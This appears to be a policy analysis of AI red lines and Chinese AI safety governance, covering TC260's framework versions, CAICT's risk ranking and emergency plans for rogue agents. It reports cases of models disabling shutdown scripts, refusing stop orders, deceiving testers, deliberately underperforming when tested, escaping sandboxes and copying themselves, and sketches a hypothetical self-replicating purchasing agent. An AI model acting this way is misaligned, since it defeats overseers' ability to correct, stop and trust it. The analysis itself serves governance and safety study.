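A government can limit a gradual harm by setting a minimum or maximum for the overall condition. Governments limit the amount of nitrate in drinking water without deciding which farmer used too much fertiliser. China's farmland red line also works this way. For AI, a regulator could require the ministry to keep enough trained officials to decide claims by hand, and the laboratories to test every model for at least 12 weeks. The state of public knowledge would be harder to protect because there is no agreed way to measure it.

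Bottom-line thinking suits gradual harms better than a list of forbidden acts does. Wang Yingchun's three bottom lines, which China Daily reported, are all conditions to preserve. One is social stability, which a slow decline can threaten as much as a sudden attack can. The Beijing list and Zeng's instead consist of things that AI systems must not do or be able to do. If party doctrine had determined what the scientists listed, their lists would probably include minimum conditions like Wang's.

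### Signs that the form selects the risks

Some Western companies state openly how they choose which risks to include, and their criteria favour sudden ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI and Meta use five criteria: a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (something AI adds to existing dangers), and either instantaneous or irremediable in its harm. A slow loss of human skill might be plausible, severe and new. But it would be hard to measure in a test of a single model, and because it isn't instantaneous, it would qualify only if people could never relearn the skill.

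The Chinese Communist Party had no influence on these criteria, yet they exclude much the same harms as the Beijing list. The criteria do not prove that the form of the lists determined which harms were left out. Neither company explains why the categories it left out fail the criteria, and a company could have chosen its categories first and written the criteria to fit them.

The Global Call offers another test because its founding text lists dangers, while its examples are prohibitions. The text warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The examples include bans on help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale persuasion, harmful interactions with children, AI control of nuclear weapons, and mass surveillance. Unemployment is the only danger in the text without a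 corresponding example. It is also the danger for which a breach would be hardest to identify, since a million redundancies can result from thousands of lawful decisions by employers.

The omission of jobs also has a political explanation. The organisers chose examples that could win broad international agreement, and governments disagree about how far to protect jobs from technology. Jobs were also absent from the six areas that the organisers say came up independently at every workshop since the launch. But the participants had come to discuss red lines, so the workshops are poor evidence of which risks they would have named as the gravest overall.

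The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists show a similar change. At Ditchley Park, participants warned that even AI systems that follow human intentions could disempower existing institutions, but none of the red lines set in Beijing five months later was specifically about this risk. The participants were not all the same people, so they may have had different priorities.

Zeng Yi's 2024 red lines cover only disasters that AI itself causes, so they leave out the case of a man who asks an AI about his plan to destroy humanity, mistakes its neutral analysis for approval and carries out the plan. They also leave out a collapse that happens because the world stopped developing AI.

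The World Internet Conference risk assessment that Zeng co-led in 2026 has a category for "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", meaning imbalances that build up through long use of AI, for instance in employment and education. The report recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustment for these, and reserves capability thresholds for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

Zeng included gradual harms in the report but not in his red lines. This is some evidence that the form matters, but it doesn't isolate its effect, because the two documents differ in other ways too. The earlier paper was only about extinction and similar disasters, while the report covers AI risk in general and had dozens of contributors from companies, universities and state bodies.

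### Shared authors and borrowed ideas

Shared authorship accounts for much of the overlap between the Beijing list and the Global Call. Yao, Zeng, Xue, Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both, and the Global Call's example on self-replication credits the consensus among Chinese and American scientists. Russell also helped write the World Economic Forum's examples, and three of them, on replication, weapons and breaking into computers, repeat lines from the Beijing list almost directly.

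It accounts less well for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since nobody from either company signed the Beijing statement. But their staff read the same AI safety research as the signatories, and each group has drawn on the other's ideas. The yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* builds on policies like Anthropic's. The Global Call's organisers treat the companies' frameworks as early versions of red lines, citing OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models with critical cyberattack ability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

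Chinese doctrine therefore explains little about which risks the lists name. Western companies cover the same main dangers without it, and Chinese scientists cover them in a form that doesn't follow it closely. Doctrine may still affect how warmly officials in Beijing receive a finished list.

### Mass action and persuasion

The two lists written entirely by Chinese organisations, Zeng's and the Shanghai framework, both cover mass manipulation, while the joint Beijing list does not. This difference does fit a Chinese explanation, because Chinese regulators have policed public information for decades and researchers who work with them may think of mass influence as a safety problem.

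But two lists are a small sample, and Google DeepMind and the Global Call cover the same danger. Concern about mass surveillance, which Zeng's line on mass action also includes, is shared outside China too. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Zeng's line is unusual because it exempts actions that society has approved. The Global Call's example has no such exception, so a government that claimed public support for its surveillance could defend itself more easily under Zeng's line.

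Persuasion may also get attention in China for a technical reason. A company that runs its own model can add a hidden mark to the model's output. Tse and colleagues point out that people who download an open-weight model can remove such marks or run the model without them, which makes mass manipulation cheaper and harder to trace. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models heavily, so they have more reason to worry about this than companies that don't release their models' weights.

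Persuasion is hard to cover with a red line because its effects vary between people and often appear late. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. They had trouble saying how much manipulation should count as "material", and how anyone could prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological injury. Several participants worried that regulators might never act if they waited for the quantifiable evidence the industry wanted.

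Some participants proposed forbidding an ability instead of the harm. Under their proposal, developers could not release a system shown to change beliefs, or make users emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of many users. Researchers could measure this ability by comparing what people achieve alone, what they achieve with an AI's help, and what the AI achieves by itself. For example, if a human speaker changes the minds of 10 listeners in 100 and an AI system changes 30, a regulator could use those figures to set a limit.

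Shanghai AI Laboratory's count of changed opinions works in a similar way. Such a number has faults, but it lets a regulator act before a slow harm becomes visible. Red lines can therefore cover a gradual harm if experts find an ability that makes the harm possible and a way to test for that ability. They have done so for persuasion, but it is hard to see which ability of a single model they would test to prevent mass unemployment or a race between laboratories.

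### Whether the risks came first

The influence may also run the other way. Scientists who already feared replication and engineered weapons could have chosen red lines because those dangers are easy to forbid. Their fears predate the lists. Zeng and colleagues cite books by Bostrom (2014) and Russell (2019) on the danger that AI will marginalise humanity.

Some items on the Beijing list are hard to state as clear prohibitions. The red line on power-seeking depends on the vague word "unduly". Participants in the London discussion thought that any threshold for AI self-improvement would look arbitrary, because improvement is continuous and AI systems already help to train other AI systems. A group that wanted only clear prohibitions would have dropped both items, so the Beijing signatories presumably kept them because they thought the dangers too important to leave out.

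Both of the large joint projects called for red lines before settling which risks the lines should cover. The Ditchley Park signatories asked for red lines before anyone had said where to draw them. The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines without endorsing any specific one, and *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda for following it up, includes "Identifying Good Red Lines" among the projects still to be done.

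The two accounts are compatible. Experts drew on risks they already feared, and the red-line format made some of these easier to include than others. The format mattered little for weapons and cyberattacks, which most experts would put near the top of a list in any format. It probably mattered most for gradual harms, which several of the same people describe in warnings or risk assessments. Researchers could test this directly by asking a random half of a group of experts for the ten gravest risks from AI and the other half for ten red lines, then comparing the answers.

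### Red lines for jobs and data

Chinese experts use the term for more than the behaviour of AI systems. In the slides for his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng put "Human Redlines" next to "AI Redlines" under the rule that people must not give up meaningful and sufficient control. A rule for people could apply to the minister in the welfare example, who gave up control without any misconduct by the AI. It would still have to define "sufficient", which is the hard part of any rule against gradual change.

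Government advisers went further in March 2025 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, China. They called for the government to set red lines in response to job losses and threats to data security, as Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of the State Council, said that AI deployment could not be left entirely to the market. She wanted "careful scrutiny" of uses that replace workers without improving services or the environment. Xue Lan, who had signed the Beijing statement a year earlier, suggested clear red lines for AI applications.

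Jiang's proposal is a reasonable policy but not a red line in the strict sense, because it makes an exception for benefits. Suppose a company replaces 200 call-centre workers with an AI system. It should expect scrutiny if it has only saved on wages, but if the average wait falls from five minutes to four, it can say that it has improved the service. Almost every employer could find an improvement of that size. Applying the rule would therefore mean judging how much benefit justifies how many lost jobs, which a red line is supposed to make unnecessary.

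Data security suits the red-line form much better. A rule that no hospital may send identifiable patient records to an outside AI model forbids a definite act, and an inspector can check the hospital's computer logs for violations. It is less clear that a leak of records belongs in the same class as an engineered pandemic. Russell and his colleagues also list the disclosure of private information as an example of a red line, so Chinese advisers are not alone in applying the term to harms short of catastrophe.

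The wider use of red lines could help scientists who worry about extinction. Officials who deal with employment and data are unlikely to read papers on self-replication, but they may find it easier to accept a ban on dangerous AI behaviour if they already enforce other limits on AI. Xue is well placed to make that connection because he advises the State Council and has supported red lines in both settings.

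The danger is that officials will learn to treat red lines as negotiable. A developer whose model copied itself without permission could argue, as an employer might about jobs, that the extra copies made the service faster. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's replication test, models copied themselves to speed up the service.

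## How Chinese state bodies rank loss of control against other risks

In November 2025 the state think tank CAICT published a report that ranked AI risks by their priority for regulators and rated loss of control medium-to-low. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT accepted that human-level AI might escape control but thought this unlikely in the near term. Ten months later TC260, the standards committee behind the official AI safety framework, described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts and models that had broken into real computer systems to improve their test scores.

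### Three versions of the official framework

TC260 has issued a new version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. Version 1.0 (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks. It places it under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility, and treats it as a risk only for "the future". TC260 recommended two technical measures for ethical risks as a group: checking data and outputs for discrimination, and giving AI systems in key sectors emergency controls. Such controls might let a power company switch off a faulty program, but they would not stop a program from acquiring computing power elsewhere.

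Version 1.0 was much more specific about weapons. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This warning is broader than the Beijing red line, which for nuclear weapons covers only design. TC260 said developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets and get better at tracing how customers used their systems.

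Political content was also prominent. TC260 warned of threats to "ideological security" in the first entry of its list of risks from using AI, and it gave "cognitive warfare" its own entry. TC260 did not present the order of the list as a ranking, but a company trying to comply would have found more to do about content and weapons than about loss of control.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 now described AI making a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathering resources, copying itself and seeking power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which was the basis for Wang Yingchun's commentary on bottom lines. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the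 second to an instruction manual. The second version has more than 30 measures, including kill switches and ways for developers to return to an earlier version of a model. It also keeps the first version's warning about knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons.

TC260 did not address every risk in equal detail. The Carnegie Endowment notes that TC260 warned of criminals using open-source models to train "malicious models", but proposed only better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. That measure is aimed at flaws that spread by accident, so it would do little to stop criminals who retrain models on purpose.

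TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a present risk. One of the first risks it lists is that a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities and refuse instructions. It also cites reported cases. Some models refused users' instructions to stop and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and others broke out of isolation and entered outside systems.

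These cases are close to the Beijing lines on deception and cyberattacks. TC260 even describes an agent that decides by itself to attack another system because doing so would help it finish a legitimate task. The committee says this could, in severe cases, cause widespread incidents without warning. But it puts the escape of AI from human control in a separate class of "derivative" risks, along with harm to society and the environment, and says only that such an escape may occur. The preface calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

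The framework has also expanded what it sets out to protect. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. By 2026 it had added threats to human survival and development, and an instruction to hold strictly to the safety bottom line. It also called for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Yet version 3.0, like version 1.0, names innovation as the first priority.

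Political dangers remain alongside these additions. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, finds that version 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss and adds ideological security, cognitive warfare and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI's computing infrastructure, since they could cut off chips and software. The "inherent" risks therefore include both a shortage of chips and a model that deceives its testers. This class is so broad that we can infer little about a risk's priority from its inclusion.

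### How the framework grades risks

The framework has a method for setting priorities. When the internet regulator announced version 2.0, it said TC260 was still "exploring risk grading methods". Under version 3.0, regulators and companies grade a risk by where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is, then match the safeguards to the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades and that each industry writes its own detailed rules.

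The three factors are a practical way to grade products because a hospital can apply them without estimating the probability of disaster. For example, software that adjusts the drugs of 10,000 patients clearly needs stronger safeguards than software that books appointments at one clinic.

The grading works less well for loss of control, because the most dangerous system may not be a product yet. If a laboratory were testing a new model that only 200 of its engineers could use, the model would score very high for intelligence but low for scale, and a closed test doesn't look like a sensitive use. A chatbot with 50 million users might get a higher grade. But some of the incidents that TC260 describes happened during tests, when a model may have no customers. The grading needs an exception for these models, such as a rule that very high intelligence alone puts a system in the top grade. It is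 also unclear which industry would write the detailed rules for a general-purpose model that no industry uses yet.

### Working through CAICT's ranking

CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Under a method like this, a risk of the greatest severity can still rank near the bottom if it scores low on the other two criteria.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood soon | Severity × likelihood | Place by score | Place by worst case |
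|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code for criminals | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| False information | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Help with a chemical weapon | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A strict worst-case planner ranks risks by severity alone, which moves loss of control from last place to first. Both rankings can come from the same person's scores, so they don't reflect different beliefs about AI.

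A small change in the likelihood score for loss of control can change the ranking. If an analyst raised it from 1 to 3, the total would be 15 and loss of control would rank first. Because the scale stops at 5, an accident that killed 50,000 people and one that killed everybody might also both get the top score, which makes extinction look less exceptional than it is.

Adding technological maturity as a criterion can widen the gap. Suppose the analyst multiplies by a third score, 5 for false information and 1 for loss of control, because no system can yet escape for good. False information then has 50 points and loss of control still has 5, which is a tenth as many instead of half. But the immaturity of the technology was presumably the main reason for thinking loss of control unlikely soon, so the analyst has counted it twice. CAICT may have combined its criteria more carefully, but anyone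 who ranks risks by both likelihood and maturity has to deal with this overlap.

A regulator deciding what to do this year can reasonably favour harms that are already happening. CAICT's own tests found two programming models that posed a high risk of helping attackers, and people can reduce that risk now. But safeguards take time to prepare. TC260 first described loss of control in September 2024, and two years later China had only begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for AI agents. If loss of control might arrive in five years and the rules take four, work has to start within a year, even if the danger is unlikely today.

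CAICT's ranking is a reasonable guide to which risks to deal with first. Planners who follow bottom-line thinking would concentrate instead on which risks to prepare for first, and the ranking is a poor guide to that. They would clearly put loss of control at the top only if they ranked risks by lives lost, because Xi's 2018 definition would cover political upheaval as well as extinction.

### Whether the ranking has moved

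CAICT doesn't seem to have published a new ranking since November 2025, so the best evidence of its priorities is what it tests. When it launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, the topics included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. These titles suggest that the benchmark asks whether a model expresses a wish for power, which is different from testing whether it would take power. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations.

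Jeffrey Ding, the American political scientist who writes ChinAI, first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but he corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed the tests of programming models. The new round has five categories: AI's internal safety, platforms, applications, infrastructure and the use of AI for security. Ding highlights tests of programming models, smartphones, development platforms and AI agents that carry out security work. Another test measures the "autonomy rate" of AI programming. None of these is by name a test for deception or escape.

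The autonomy rate could still be useful as a warning sign. If it measures how much of a programming job a model can finish without help, a rising rate would indicate that models are gaining some of the skills needed to escape. A high rate would not show that a model is inclined to escape, and a company selling the model would advertise the rate as a strength.

The reason CAICT gave for its ranking has become weaker, however. An analyst could split the danger into four steps: a system can act against its operators, it does so unprompted, people fail to stop it, and the damage is permanent. The cases TC260 lists bear on the first two steps, as does an August 2026 incident in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. People regained control in the known cases, so they provide less evidence about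 the last two steps. The analyst should raise the overall likelihood, but by less than the headlines might suggest.

CAICT had also expressed some doubt in a 2025 governance report, produced with people from the industry and public security ministries. The report listed "value alignment lapses", in which a system stops following human values, among the "unknown risks" of fast-growing capabilities. Bottom-line thinking calls for preparing for such a risk even though its likelihood is unknown. A planner who mistakes an unknown likelihood for a low one will put the danger near the bottom of the list.

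The internet regulator, at least, has become more outspoken about loss of control. Outlook India reported that Wang Lihong, an official at the regulator, called on 1 September 2026 for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real production systems. On 10 September, AI Safety in China reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

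### Leaders and ministries

The party's top leadership has also taken up loss of control. In July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He called for human control of AI and asked officials to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, but gave no order of priority. These two classes of risk are nearly the same as TC260's, so he was using the regulators' vocabulary.

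At Davos in early 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the party's seven top leaders, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", which implies that the danger is likely. He was talking about a race between countries, which is only one possible cause of losing control. He argued for safeguards, but he also wanted AI to advance quickly. According to AI Safety in China's account of the speech, he compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which a driver can't accelerate on a motorway with confidence.

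The strongest evidence against a general change of priorities is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists his six risks in order.

1. Hostile forces use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to threaten China's political system and ideology.
2. AI transforms cyberattacks and makes them cheaper. Chen names the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
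3. Chinese users leak secrets by putting them into foreign AI products.
4. Some countries use export controls and closed systems to monopolise the technology.
5. AI develops faster than laws and ethical rules.
6. AI changes the nature of war.

The list does not include loss of control. In the first four items, the danger comes mainly from foreigners or careless users, and the AI follows instructions. A model that deceived its own developers might fall under the fifth item, but only as another problem the law had not foreseen.

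Chen's essay appeared within days of version 3.0, in a magazine about internet affairs, so the omission can't be due to the subject being new. His job may explain it. His ministry catches spies and protects the political system, so a minister of state security would be expected to begin a list of risks with threats of that kind. Other bodies probably also focus on the risks closest to their work. TC260 writes cybersecurity standards and describes agents that break into networks. CAICT serves the industry ministry and tests products that companies sell.

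The official white paper on arms control only partly fits this pattern. It highlights the risks of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses. But AI Safety in China points out that the white paper doesn't address AI's other possible contributions to weapons of mass destruction, or cyberattacks. One would expect arms control diplomats to be at least as worried about nuclear and biological weapons as TC260 was in 2024. The narrow wording may reflect which treaty talks were under way, or just which office wrote the passage.

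Experts outside the ministries gave catastrophe more prominence. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference proposed a UN-centred framework for governing frontier AI, and the conference's 2026 report has a category for catastrophic and existential risks. Neither document is binding, but they show that scholars can put these dangers first at an event the Chinese state supports.

### Turning the worst case into procedure

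Officials can use a ranking to decide what to work on, but they also need to know what to do when something goes wrong. Emergency planning suits bottom-line thinking because a planner can write instructions for an event without estimating its probability.

The parts of such a plan are already in Chinese policy. A May 2026 policy tells developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Version 3.0 of the framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. According to OhmyNews, its appendix on agents also covers their whole life cycle. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, staff cancel its passwords and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages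 its employees.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent finds it can work faster by renting computers abroad and starts copies of itself on them. If agents were barred from opening accounts with new suppliers without approval, the first rental would set off an alarm. An engineer on duty would then freeze the agent's payments and passwords. Her colleagues would search for copies using the agent's identity and contact the companies that own the rented machines. They would return to an older purchasing program while investigators worked out what had happened.

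The engineer needs permission to act alone. If each copy made another every ten minutes, one agent would become 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two. A plan that made her wait two hours for a committee would fail completely, however careful it looked. A good plan therefore settles in advance who may cut off the system, and protects her from punishment if the alarm proves false.

Many ordinary emergency plans, such as a company's checklist for data leaks, rely on the system not interfering with the response. The models in TC260's examples had rewritten shutdown scripts, so the engineer's shutdown switch has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. A drill would be of little use unless the testers let the agent try to prevent the shutdown.

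A Chinese standards body has published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. AI Safety in China finds that they set out basic procedures and mention frontier risks only briefly. Basic procedures are useful, because a company that doesn't know who is on duty will not cope with an escaped AI agent. But a company could follow the guidelines fully without ever rehearsing the worst case.

Somebody must also have the power to stop work at more than one company. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has proposed that the State Council, China's cabinet, should be able to suspend dangerous AI development. It could then enforce a red line, provided that a law also specified what evidence it needs and how quickly it must decide. The power would be most useful before a laboratory finishes training a model, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

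### From warnings to tests and binding rules

TC260's framework is guidance, so a company that ignores its passage on deception hasn't broken a law. The framework still has some force in China, where companies depend on regulators' goodwill. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law describes it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He also thinks customers will trust a company more if it follows the framework.

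The May 2026 policy on agents has more political weight because it comes from the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, notes that the policy sets bottom-line requirements for safety but is still a policy document. The policy warns of "operational loss of control", which in context seems to mean an agent exceeding its instructions, such as by making unapproved payments, rather than humans losing control over AI. It also says that users should keep the final decision. Controls on agents that exceed their instructions may help prevent the larger loss of control, but officials can report progress on "loss of control" without having done anything about superintelligence.

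Testing is at an early stage. CAICT invites companies to register for its evaluations and gives them certificates afterwards, so a laboratory with a worrying model can presumably stay away. Many of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so customers can't tell which models did badly. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, says that China still needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks would matter most for deception by models, because a company has little reason to look hard for it.

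The state treats political content very differently from loss of control, since chatbots have to pass an official test of their answers before release. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. The state was willing to hold up a promising industry while it wrote these rules, which dealt heavily with what chatbots may say.

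There is no similar check for loss of control. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This is very close to the voluntary ethics that Wang Yanyu dismissed as inadequate in 2020.

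AI Safety in China found that China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, also dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. TC260 later published a 90-page study of AI agents that identifies 11 threats. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the study mostly covers near-term problems such as leaked data and misused tools, though it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

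In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese policy and industry people were still mainly occupied with American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Many thought China already had a fairly complete AI governance system and saw no reason to let the United States lead the discussion of safety. The article predates Xi's speech and version 3.0, so it may understate current concern. But its findings closely match the binding rules, which change more slowly than speeches.

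Content rules are ahead of rules on loss of control partly because they are easier to write. An official can read a chatbot's answer and quickly judge whether the party would object to it, but no inspector can yet tell from a model's answers whether it would evade a shutdown. China's internet regulators also already had the staff and routines for policing content. The head start therefore doesn't prove that officials have compared the two risks and judged forbidden content to be worse. But companies respond to what regulators check, so a Chinese developer with one safety team has good reason to assign it to content.

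The compulsory standard for AI agents could change that. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world, and China's diplomats say that research on a broader AI law is speeding up. The agent standard's effect will depend on what it requires developers to test. If it covers only leaked passwords and unapproved payments, broader loss of control will still be addressed only in speeches and voluntary guidance. If developers have to show that an agent can't disable its own shutdown, inspectors will be able to check this before release, as they already check chatbots' political answers.
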